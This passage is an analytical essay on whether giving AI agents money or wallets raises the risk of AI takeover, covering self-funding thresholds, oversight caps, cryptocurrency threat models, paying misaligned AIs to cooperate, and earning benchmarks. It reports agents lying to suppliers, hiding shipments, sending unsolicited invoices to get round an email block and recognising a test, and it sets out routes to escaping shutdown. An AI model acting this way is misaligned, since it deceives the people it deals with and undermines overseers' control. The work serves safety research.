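A modest sum might be enough if it took an agent past some threshold. An obvious candidate is the cost of staying in operation, since an agent that pays its own bills no longer needs a person to pay them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent economically self-sustained when its expected revenue over some period, E[*R*], at least covers its costs:

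E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(retries)

The last term covers money wasted on failed attempts. They cite a cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for one cheap system. At that rate, how long a grant lasts depends heavily on what the agent earns.

| Daily earnings | $100 lasts | $10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 days | 14 months |
| $20 | 25 days | nearly 7 years |
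| $24 or more | indefinitely | indefinitely |

So a grant of a few thousand dollars could matter a great deal to an agent that almost breaks even. It would matter much less to one that already breaks even, and it would only delay the point at which an agent that earns nothing runs out of money. Going from no money to $10,000 might change an agent's prospects more than going from $10,000 to $1 million, which comparing each sum with the price of a data centre would not show. But a dollar an hour is the price of a cheap system. At $104 a day, the leading-model AI in the first table would spend $10,000 in about three months.

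Breaking even doesn't free an agent from human control. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, from tools that rely on a sponsor to agents that fund, copy and modify themselves. An agent that only covers its costs is at the second level. It still runs on a particular host, and it stops if somebody shuts that host down, however much money it has. To reach the third level, it has to start new copies on other machines faster than people can shut down the old ones.

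Money helps with this, but the price of a server is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The agent needs accounts that a host may offer only to customers it can identify. It also needs a model to run on, and a company that provides one over the internet can refuse to serve it. The agent can avoid that problem by running a model that anyone can download, but that model may be less capable.

The price hardly matters for some first steps. Asianet Newsable gives Nebius's October rate for a unit of ordinary computing as 1.5 cents an hour, or about $11 a month before the cost of memory. One unit can't run a large AI model, but it is enough to store files or run a simple program outside the agent's usual system. The agent may, however, lack a means of payment that the host will accept. If so, a working card with a $20 limit would give it most of what a $20,000 limit would for these steps.

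### How the terms change what a sum can do

Carlsmith's contractor, Bob, gets paid but can't use the company's bank account. His employer would presumably keep the login from him even if the account held less than his annual pay. His wages arrive in instalments, after he has done the work, and stop if he misbehaves. With the login, he could take everything in the account in one night. The employer would therefore learn very little about the risk of giving him the login by comparing the account balance with his pay.

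People who fear that an AI agent will gain power want to limit what it can do independently, as well as protect the company's account. Wages protect the company well, but they could give an agent more independence than a login would. Bob, the contractor, owns his pay, so he can save it for years or use it to hire a lawyer against his employer. An agent with only a login must use its owner's money, and the owner can change the password.

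One way to compare arrangements is by how much money an agent could divert before someone stopped it. For an account with a daily cap, this is roughly the cap times the number of days until someone checks, up to the full balance.

| Account | Balance | Daily cap | Someone looks after | Amount the agent could divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card with a monthly statement | $50,000 | $100 | 30 days | $3,000 |
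| Card with a daily alert | $50,000 | $100 | 1 day | $100 |
| Wallet that nobody checks | $5,000 | None | Never | $5,000 |

In these invented accounts, one of the smaller balances creates the largest exposure. The two cards have the same money and the same cap, but their exposure differs thirtyfold because someone checks one more often than the other. Restricting merchants could lower the exposure further. If none of the approved shops sells computing power, the agent can't use even the first $100 to rent a server, though it might still buy something it could resell.

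Revoking access protects only unspent money, so it works best with a low cap or frequent checks. Traceability lets people find out afterwards where the money went. It doesn't prevent a payment, but an agent that expects to be traced may decide that the payment isn't worth the risk. A patient agent could also behave well until it had a use for the money, in which case a long clean record would be weak evidence of what it might do with the remaining balance.

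The same choices arise when an agent makes copies of itself. Qu and colleagues compare several arrangements for the money that such copies earn. The developer loses control of the funds if each copy has its own wallet, but can restrain the copies by withdrawing money if they all share a wallet that the developer set up. The copies might earn exactly as much in either case. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because the developer profits from them. This is mildly reassuring if the copies have only a shared wallet, but much less so if they also keep private ones, since a developer who collects the tax has a reason to leave the private wallets in place.

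### Cryptocurrency and the difference between automation and autonomy

A bank can refuse to open an account for an agent, freeze the account later or reverse a payment. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency removes many of these chances to intervene, and so creates dangers that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They call these dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

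Autonomy here means that nobody can easily stop the agent's payments. Cryptocurrencies run on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, and generally no single party can halt or undo a transaction. Anonymity means that a payment comes from an address instead of a named person. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent sent it, or whether the sender was an agent. An agent secretly raising money could therefore look like any other trader.

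Automaticity involves smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when a condition is met. A criminal might normally hesitate to work for a stranger who may not pay. With a smart contract, the stranger can't back out once the work is done, so an agent could hire people who don't trust it and don't know it is an AI.

Marino and Juels imagine a case that combines the three. Someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, and investigators struggle to trace it to the agent. The agent bets some of the proceeds that certain politicians will die, then publishes a second contract that offers a bounty for killing them. The bounty could remain long after people had shut the agent down.

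That last detail matters most to the dispute about budgets. Shutting down an agent that has a payment card also ends its spending, apart from orders already placed, but money in a smart contract can keep attracting people to the agent's plan after the agent no longer exists. Even a fairly small sum could do this if it were enough to tempt somebody.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) attaches much less importance to wallets. The survey lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and survive without help. It distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it can act on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if people can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the agent more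 intelligent and the agent's operators can still turn off the servers. It does provide automation, meaning that the agent can make payments without a person approving each one, but ordinary financial systems can provide that too.

Juels is an author of the first paper and an editor of the survey, and the two works conflict less than they seem to. Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with stopping the payments, while this part of the survey is about stopping the agent. If an agent with a wallet runs on a company's server, the company can turn it off in a moment but can't recover what it has already spent. The survey's opening summary also warns that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralisation could produce agents that nobody can stop. Marino and Juels describe projects that already let developers run agents on decentralised networks, where there may be no single operator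 who can turn them off. Whether such an agent can be stopped depends more on its hosting than on its wallet, though it would presumably need the wallet to pay for the hosting.

So the survey is right that a wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent, but automating payments is still an important change. When a person has to approve each payment, that may be the only time anyone looks at what the agent is buying. If no one sees the purchases, operators are less likely to find a reason to turn off a server. The same is true of an ordinary card that doesn't require approvals.

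Marino and Juels accept that a blockchain's protections have gaps. An agent that wants to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money may have to use an exchange that checks its customers' identities. The companies behind some stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, can freeze funds. Most blockchains are also public, so once investigators have linked an address to an agent, they can look up that address's other payments. People have also reversed transactions on a major blockchain at least once. Cryptocurrency therefore protects an agent less than its reputation suggests, although agents could use lax exchanges or services that disguise where funds came from.

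The checks at exchanges matter less if an agent never needs ordinary money. Qu and colleagues point to services that already accept cryptocurrency for the use of AI models, and to newer ones that accept it for cloud computing. An agent could use these to pay for its own operation without visiting an exchange, though it would have more trouble paying a factory or a landlord. Cryptocurrency may therefore be least restricted for the purchases that would help an agent keep running, and a small sum could be enough for those purchases.

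Most of the remedies that Marino and Juels want researchers to explore would change the terms of a wallet. They include spending limits, reversible transactions, a way to switch off smart contracts, and wallets that require a person's signature as well as the agent's for each payment. An agent with $1 million in a wallet that requires both signatures may be less independent than one with sole control of $500, which would cover three weeks of hosting at a dollar an hour. This depends on the person reading what they sign. Marino and Juels suggest further research on how an agent might trick people into approving payments automatically.

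## Incentive models in which paying AI systems lowers the risk

The effects considered so far mostly raise *c*, the chance that an attempt at power succeeds. Money might also lower *s*, the chance that an agent makes the attempt. *Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates this with an AI that has ended up wanting to make paperclips. If it starts making them without permission, its developers will modify it or shut it down, and if it does as it's told, it won't make any. A rebellion might fail, but the AI has little to lose by trying. Suppose the developers instead pay it a wage that it can spend on paperclips, and stop the wage if it misbehaves. If it rebelled and failed, it would lose all the paperclips it could have bought.

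This argument supports only some kinds of access to money. A shopping agent with a capped card uses its user's money to buy the user's groceries, so losing the card wouldn't matter to the agent unless it cared about the groceries. The card may raise *c* slightly without giving the agent any new reason to behave. Access to money lowers *s* in this way only if the agent can use the money for its own goals and expects to lose it by rebelling. That requires ownership or something close to it, which the payment features announced by Meta and OpenAI don't offer.

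### How large the offer must be

The paper's main example is the AI described earlier, which values *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

Having nothing is worth 0 to this AI, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. Suppose that it gives itself a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, which would bring it almost unlimited wealth, and that a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. The developers promise it *x* dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

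0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

This simplifies to *e*^(−0.01*x*) < 1/51, so *x* must be more than 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. The paper gives about $394. Here *x* is the present value of everything the AI expects to receive. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, an income of about $39 a year, or about ten cents a day, is enough.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If the AI puts a probability *p* on receiving the payment and *q* on winning a rebellion, the offer must satisfy

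*x* > (1/α) × ln(*p*/(*p* − *q*))

where α measures the AI's dislike of risk and is 0.01 in the main example. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good, needs a share of everything greater than *q*/*p*. The table gives the minimum offer for each kind of AI when *q* is 50%.

| Chance the AI puts on payment | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
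| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million | 98% of everything |
| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million | 83% of everything |
| 90% | $81 | $811,000 | 56% of everything |
| 100% | $69 | $693,000 | 50% of everything |

Even if it trusts the developers completely, the linear AI requires an offer of more than half the world's resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives several reasons not to offer that much: the payment would be enormous, an AI with half the world's resources might be well placed to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer anyway.

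In these calculations, raising the first AI's confidence in payment from 51% to 90% cuts the price of its cooperation by about four-fifths. But if an AI thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid, no sum will buy its cooperation, however much it dislikes risk. Extremely powerful AI systems may be in this position, according to the paper, which proposes trying to make deals with weaker ones first.

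The middle column shows how a larger payment brings back the worry about *c*. The paper converts $3.94 million into a wage of about $1,000 a day, and argues that a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more. That may be true, but $1,000 a day would also pay for nine extra copies of a leading AI at the running costs given earlier.

A payment achieves little if it dissuades only agents that would have failed anyway. In the model, payment prevents many successful rebellions by risk-averse AIs but very few by linear ones. Suppose a group of misaligned AIs have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each judges its own chance correctly. If they all rebel, half succeed. If they are linear, a fully trusted promise of 1% of everything dissuades only those with less than a 1% chance, so successful rebellions fall from 50% to 49.995% of the group. If they instead have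 α = 0.01 and are 90% confident of receiving $1,000, nearly all those with less than a 90% chance of success cooperate, and successful rebellions fall to about 9.5%. The AIs that still rebel are the most dangerous, but many that would have succeeded now cooperate.

The paper argues against making the AI dislike risk even more, although this would lower the price further, because such an AI would be prone to petty theft. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI with α = 0.01 would cooperate, but with α = 1 it would steal the $10, because $10 is already worth nearly as much to it as any larger sum.

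### Whether caution survives higher stakes

A risk-averse AI might prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that such preferences seem unwise to people, but argues that they are consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by selling it a series of trades that leave it worse off. The AI would therefore have no obvious reason to abandon its preferences on reflection. Creating such an AI is the harder problem, because developers can train it with small bets but can't offer it a real chance to take over the world and correct it if it accepts.

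Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how far caution learned from small bets carries over to enormous ones. They trained language models to choose cautiously when prizes were at most $100, then gave them hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. An option representing cooperation offered a good chance of a moderate sum, while one representing rebellion offered a lower chance of a vastly larger sum.

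Before training, the main model, Qwen3-8B, chose cooperation about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. Training on worked answers raised this to around 70%, whether or not the training included some questions with two equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran brought it to 39%. So caution about $100 does carry over to the highest stakes to some extent. But a safeguard that fails nearly a third of the time is weak, and Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

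In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models using a description of the agent they wanted instead of examples of correct choices. They wrote twelve versions of a first-person description in which the agent explains, for example, that extra money and computing power quickly lose their value for it. They then trained the models to behave as if they were always given the description. The table gives the share of cautious choices at the highest stakes. Tie training is the version of the earlier method that includes equally good options.

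| Model | Before training | Best of the twelve descriptions | Tie training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 88% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 97% | 87% |

The Gemma results are much better than anything Zhang and colleagues achieved with Qwen3-8B, but they depended heavily on wording. In the largest Gemma model, twelve descriptions meant to describe the same character produced results from 38% to 97%. The Qwen models could also follow the descriptions when given the text, but training them to do so without it worked poorly.

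The most successful description also made the largest Gemma model too cautious. On problems where the wrong answer represented stealing a small sum, the model's share of correct choices fell from 82% to 62%. *Risk-Averse AIs* warned about this kind of petty theft. The model's preference for immediate rewards, measured by questionnaire, rose from 7% to 36%, but its stated interest in wealth and power hardly changed. With tie training, the same model chose correctly on 99% of the theft problems, but its caution about money carried over less well to computing time, and an AI that was cautious only about money might still gamble on seizing a data centre.

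These are answers to hypothetical questions, and an AI that planned to rebel would have good reason to answer them cautiously. Even if the answers are accurate, 97% is low for a choice that an AI makes often. If the choices were independent, such a model would have only about a 3% chance of making 100 of them without picking rebellion. The payment would not have prevented those rebellions, though most of them might fail.

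### Deals with AI systems that can't win alone

The calculation for linear AIs assumed an AI that could take over by itself. A weaker AI might have little chance of doing so, and might expect its developers to replace it within a year. Its best option could be to help a more capable successor rebel, perhaps by leaving a security flaw in the company's software. But the successor might not share the weaker AI's goals or feel any obligation to help it in return.

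Davidson (2023), in *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, sets out when such an AI should side with people instead. Let *V* be the value it places on the payment, *T* the value it places on a takeover by AI systems, *h* the chance that humans stay in control, and *d* the amount by which its own disloyalty would reduce that chance. It cooperates if

*V* × *h* > (*T* − *V*) × *d*

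Suppose an AI values a takeover (*T*) 100 times as much as the payment, and humans have an 80% chance of staying in control. The AI cooperates as long as its disloyalty would change the outcome by less than about 0.8 percentage points. An AI with an even chance of taking over on its own would refuse the same offer. Developers can also reduce *T*. Davidson suggests varying the training of successive generations so that, if they turn out misaligned, they want different things. If the AI valued a takeover by its successors only five times as much as the payment, it would cooperate unless it could change the outcome by 20 points.

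People can therefore buy help from an AI that isn't risk-averse, provided that it can't do much harm by itself. But rebellions by these AIs matter least, so most of the value of a deal has to come from what the AIs do in return. They could admit to being misaligned, which would warn developers not to trust similar systems. They could also look for security flaws, monitor other AIs, or stop deliberately underperforming on safety research. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives an example in which solving a safety problem would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A linear AI would want almost 2% of the universe to solve the problem, while the AI with α = 0.01 would accept about $2.

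Both kinds of deal depend on the AI believing that people will pay. Its developers control nearly everything it sees and routinely invent situations to test it, so a sincere offer may look like another test. Davidson argues that the AI would still find people easier to trust than its successors, because people can talk to it, make public promises and build a record of keeping them, while the successors don't exist yet. This is a good argument about early systems, but he is less confident about several highly capable AIs running at the same time, which might communicate secretly and find ways to prove their commitments to each other.

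Since an AI can't sign a contract, a company could give the money to a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI's interests. The trustees might hold most of it until they had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement, then spend it on anything the AI wanted that they judged harmless. This arrangement would also make it harder for the company to take the money back if it changed its mind.

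There is at least one rough estimate of what an ambitious scheme could achieve, in which a leading AI company pledges 10% of its equity to pay AI systems. The estimate multiplies five guesses:

| Guess | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the pledge persuades a given misaligned AI to cooperate | 15% |
| Reduction because some other AI might have cooperated anyway | × 50% |
| Fall in takeover risk if an AI does cooperate | × 17 percentage points |
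| Chance that AI systems often become misaligned and hide it | × 20% |
| Reduction because people might discover this without a deal | × 55% |

The result is about 0.14 percentage points, or something like 1% of the total risk. That would be a large effect for a financial arrangement, but the guesses are uncertain enough that the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation also counts only benefits, leaving out the possibility that the money would make a takeover more likely to succeed, although a tenth of a leading AI company could be worth many billions of dollars. To deal with this danger, the proposal requires people to make sure beforehand that the spending wouldn't raise the risk of takeover. On that condition, a company might, for example, let an AI direct $1 billion in return for convincing evidence of its own misalignment.

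Davidson states a similar condition more explicitly. He would reward an AI immediately for admitting that it was misaligned, perhaps by running it in a secure environment or spending money on a cause it cares about, but he would not give it "free control of resources that it could potentially use for AI takeover". The largest rewards would come only after people had solved alignment and could check what the AI had done. By then, a misaligned AI's wealth would presumably pose little danger.

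Delaying payment needn't raise the price much. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633, assuming the delay doesn't reduce the AI's trust that it will be paid. That is quite a large assumption, since the AI must believe that people will remember the promise after a period of enormous change and still want to honour it. An AI that cares only about the next week won't accept such a delay, though it may also be less interested in taking over the world.

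### Rights to own and trade

A company can make a promise more credible by making it harder to break. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes ways to do this, from personal promises by employees, through company policies and charitable trusts, to legal rights for AI systems to own property and make contracts. Advocates of such rights include Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), and Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). The safety argument is that an AI with property and trading partners would have something to lose from violence.

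Rights could protect this interest better than a wage. A wage depends on one company's goodwill, and an AI that expects the company to replace it soon has little reason to value next year's pay. If it owned its savings and could sue for unpaid wages, it could plan beyond its current job. It could also find other customers, who might pay far more than its developer would promise.

But legal protection raises the AI's confidence by limiting what people can do to it. A developer can stop paying a wage on suspicion alone, while a court might require evidence before taking an AI's property. That delay would help an AI secretly preparing to rebel as much as an honest one. Trade also has no ceiling like ten cents a day, so a capable AI could lawfully become rich. And if it valued resources linearly and had an even chance of seizing everything, it would prefer that gamble to a comfortable income.

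Whether rights lower the total risk therefore depends on when people grant them and on what the AI wants. Rights make most sense for AIs that have much to gain from trade and little chance of winning a conflict. As AI systems become more capable, their chance of winning may rise while they keep the rights they already hold, which are much harder to reconsider than a wage.

### Money that an agent could forfeit

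Wages and contracts require somebody who is able to make a deal with the agent. Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally responsible person or company. The person who launched such an agent may have died, for example, or may have deliberately set it free. They ask whether the law should require these agents to hold money that they would lose for causing harm, much as regulators require banks to hold capital so that the banks take fewer risks. They explore the idea without recommending it.

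Argentina's proposal to let AI agents run companies led the historian Yuval Noah Harari to ask what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Requiring the agent to hold money is meant to give it money to lose. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, objects more fundamentally that only humans respond to the incentives that laws create. Cowen and Pearson reply that nearly any agent needs computing power to keep running, so a fine would hurt even one whose only goal was to read Proust.

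In the earlier model, a deposit has the same effect as a guaranteed payment. An agent with α = 0.01 would turn down an even chance of owning everything if failure meant losing $70 it already had. Losing $70 wouldn't deter the linear agent. A deposit is therefore more promising against fraud and carelessness, where the gains are modest, than against an attempt to take over the world.

The scheme also has to punish the right thing. An agent is a program that calls on one or more AI models, and an owner can copy it, change its instructions or give it a different model. Cowen and Pearson discuss a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to issue a digital certificate to a kind of corporation through which AI systems would act. Courts could then fine the corporation, which would stay the same even if the agent changed. But the corporation may not be what made the decision, and if the agent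 can easily abandon it and start another, the agent loses only its deposit. The proposal also assumes an identifiable human owner, which these agents lack by definition.

To give uncontrolled agents a reason to register, Rajagopalan suggests treating an unregistered agent like a ship that sails under no country's flag, so that every law-abiding business could refuse to serve it. Companies that rent out computing power would be the obvious place to start. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that some agents would use private hardware, stolen credentials or a human who opened an account for them, but think that most would still register if operating unregistered were difficult enough. Those that didn't might include the ones people worried about most, but they would find it harder to buy things.

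The deposit requirement complicates the dispute about budgets because an agent must earn, borrow or steal the money elsewhere before it can register. So the scheme can't rely on keeping unregistered agents poor, and it may even encourage them to get rich. The deposit itself does little to raise *c* as long as the agent can't spend it, and works more like a licence the agent wants to keep than like cash. But Cowen and Pearson also expect agents to behave better because they want to build up wealth, and the agents could spend that wealth.

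### Why freedom to spend matters

The more freely an AI can spend money, the more likely it is to find something it wants to buy, so flexible payments are better at motivating an AI whose goals nobody knows. That flexibility also makes the payments more useful in a rebellion, because the AI can buy servers and hire people instead of spending the money on its ultimate goals.

People can restrict how an AI spends its money and offer a larger sum to compensate. If the restrictions make each dollar only a tenth as useful to the AI, the $393 offer rises to $3,930, which is still cheap. For the AI with α = 0.000001, the offer rises from $3.9 million to $39 million. But the required sum grows without limit as the restrictions rule out more of what the AI wants, and no sum is enough if they rule out all of it.

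Developers could try to avoid money by training an AI to care about points that they award. Points cost nothing, and the AI can't use them to rent a server. *Risk-Averse AIs* objects that the AI might also care about something else, such as paperclips, and that no number of points would then stop it from rebelling to get more paperclips. Real money is useful for almost any goal, which is why giving it to an AI is worrying, but also why it should appeal to the AI even if training went wrong in a way that nobody predicted.

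One compromise is to let the AI choose what it wants and have people buy it. This would hardly restrict an AI that wants to cure malaria, since people can buy mosquito nets as easily as it can. But an AI that wants more copies of itself running where nobody can switch them off would get nothing from this, because no sensible person would approve the purchase. Like an unpaid AI, it would have little to lose.

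## Tests of whether agents can get money without being given it

Refusing to give an AI agent money does little good if the agent can easily get the same amount elsewhere, and sceptics about budgets think that any agent capable of threatening humanity could. Two quantities make their argument precise. Let *q* be the chance that a power-seeking agent would get a particular sum by itself without anyone noticing, and let *d* be the amount by which having that sum would raise its chance of success. Without a grant, the agent gets this benefit with probability *q*. With a grant, it gets the benefit for certain. So the grant adds only

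(1 − *q*)*d*

The table applies this to three imaginary agents.

| Agent | *q* | *d* | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0.1 points | about 0.1 points |
| Middling | 50% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Very strong | 95% | 10 points | 0.5 points |

The last column shows increases in *c*, the chance that an attempt at power succeeds, so the effect on total risk is smaller. If the middling agent has a 10% chance of making an attempt, the grant raises total risk by 0.1 points.

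On these numbers, a grant matters most for agents in the middle range described earlier, but it can still matter when *q* is high. The very strong agent fails to get the money on its own only one time in twenty, yet a grant adds about five times as much risk for it as for the weak agent, because the money would be much more useful to it.

The sceptics' argument is much stronger for small sums, such as the balance on a shopping card, than for large ones, such as a company's treasury, because *q* also depends on the amount. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting $100 by itself, and $100 would raise its chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. A grant of $100 then adds 0.0001 points. If the same agent has only a 10% chance of getting $1 billion by itself, and $1 billion would raise its chance of success by 10 points, a grant of $1 billion adds 9 points.

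### What an agent risks by looking for money

The formula doesn't account for any harm to the agent from a failed attempt to get money. Carlsmith gives an example in which a laboratory sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An agent that already has a wallet doesn't need to take that risk.

Suppose the very strong agent has a 30% chance of success without the money and a 40% chance with it, and its developers shut it down whenever it fails to get the money unnoticed. If it looks for money, its chance of success is 95% of 40%, or 38%. A grant raises this to 40%, so it adds 2 points instead of 0.5. If the middling agent has a 1% chance without the money and a 3% chance with it, a grant adds 1.5 points by the same reasoning. Under these assumptions, the grant matters most for the strongest agent, because its chance of success falls the most if it is caught early.

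More generally, let *r* be the chance that looking for money leads the developers to shut the agent down, and let *c*₀ be its chance of success without the money. The grant then adds

(1 − *q*)*d* + *rc*₀

as long as the agent would have thought the search worth the risk. If it wouldn't have, the grant adds the whole of *d*. A search also takes time, and an agent that spends three months raising money gives its developers three more months to find out what it wants or replace it with a newer model.

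Catching an agent looking for money also warns developers about other copies of the same model. Giving agents money weakens this warning, even if the misaligned agent receives none. Suppose 1 in 1,000 agents is misaligned, half of the misaligned agents try to open a wallet, and 1 in 10,000 of the others do so for an innocent reason. There is then an 83% chance that an agent trying to open a wallet is misaligned. If wallets become so common that a tenth of ordinary agents open one, that chance falls to 0.5%, and hardly anyone would investigate.

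Giving an agent money could reveal a different warning sign. A developer might give an agent $50, check every purchase, and find that it had rented a server nobody asked for. An agent willing to wait before misusing money would pass this test.

### Earning money in simulated businesses

The best-known test of whether AI agents can earn money is Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent finds products, emails suppliers and tracks its stock and bank balance. A second AI system acts as a helper that fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices.

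The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent pays $2 a day for its vending machine, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record with an average final balance of $15,515. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

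These agents earned far more than they cost to run. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and cost $104. Epoch AI's summary, also called *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the record. But an agent only has to cover its costs to keep itself running.

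The simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of finding customers, since a program decides how many people buy a drink each day from factors such as price, weather and season. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs found Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. This didn't help much, and the model came twelfth. It treated its trading partners as possible fakes and a supplier's collapse as a trap, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate what it could earn in a business it believed was real.

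Andon Labs also reads the agents' reasoning and emails to see how they make their money. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had clearly invented the false one. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of them and never lied, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for success.

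Andon Labs sets the agents' goal by telling them that it will judge them solely on their final bank balance, so their behavior is better evidence of how scrupulous they are than of whether they want money. Some of them broke ordinary rules of business to increase their balance, which is worrying in an agent with a real account.

Researchers have since built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run vending machines at several sites and examines how their performance changes with the size of the business. According to its survey, earlier tests mainly judge sellers by how much money they make. For *q*, it would also help to know whether a bank, a supplier or the agent's developer would have noticed anything odd.

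### Earning money from real customers

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a browser and an email address. The agents had to choose something to sell that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They couldn't send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

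| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 found buyers for energy-code reports and funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a $503 loss for the funeral business, the largest of the 15, despite two sales.

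Many people would also fail to make a new business profitable in three days. Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. That seems fair, since one of them persuaded 11 strangers to buy something it had thought of itself.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test with fewer rules. Seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, they had made nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost around $2,800 more.

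The agents did find ways to ask for money. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked computer code for faults and advertised it by email until its email providers blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe, the payments company, would email an invoice to anyone the agent named. It sent 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, to people who hadn't ordered anything. If two of them had paid the average invoice of $247, the agent would have more than doubled its original $300. In its reasoning, the agent described the invoices as a legitimate way to make sales.

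Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained about the agent's messages. Another agent, Grok 4.5, annoyed so many job seekers with offers to rewrite their CVs that one of them started a public discussion about it. These agents weren't trying to hide, so a more careful one might have lasted longer. But these cases support the view that looking for money exposes an agent, because when it messages hundreds of strangers, any of them might complain.

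Neither test shows whether an agent could earn money from nothing, because the organisers supplied the starting money, the bank accounts and the means of taking payment. The Vending-Bench agents also start with $500. These tests are therefore not evidence that agents don't need grants. An agent without a bank account would first have to get somebody to open one or find customers willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

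The payment service could also send invoices, which gave the agent another way to reach people. Qwen 3.8 used the service to get round a limit on email. If the agent had received the same $300 on an ordinary card, without the ability to send invoices, it would have had fewer ways to reach people.

### Doing paid work

An agent might find it easier to work for existing clients than to start a business. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects, such as animation, game development and architectural design, at least as well as a human professional did. Qu and colleagues, who doubt that agents can yet support themselves for long, cite the index's original result, in which the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That 2025 figure is now badly out of date. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and that Claude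 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

So the model that lost money on all five of its businesses can match a professional on about two-fifths of these projects. This is probably because, unlike with the businesses, somebody has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and set a price. The agent also doesn't have to build a reputation, prove its identity to a freelance website or collect the payment.

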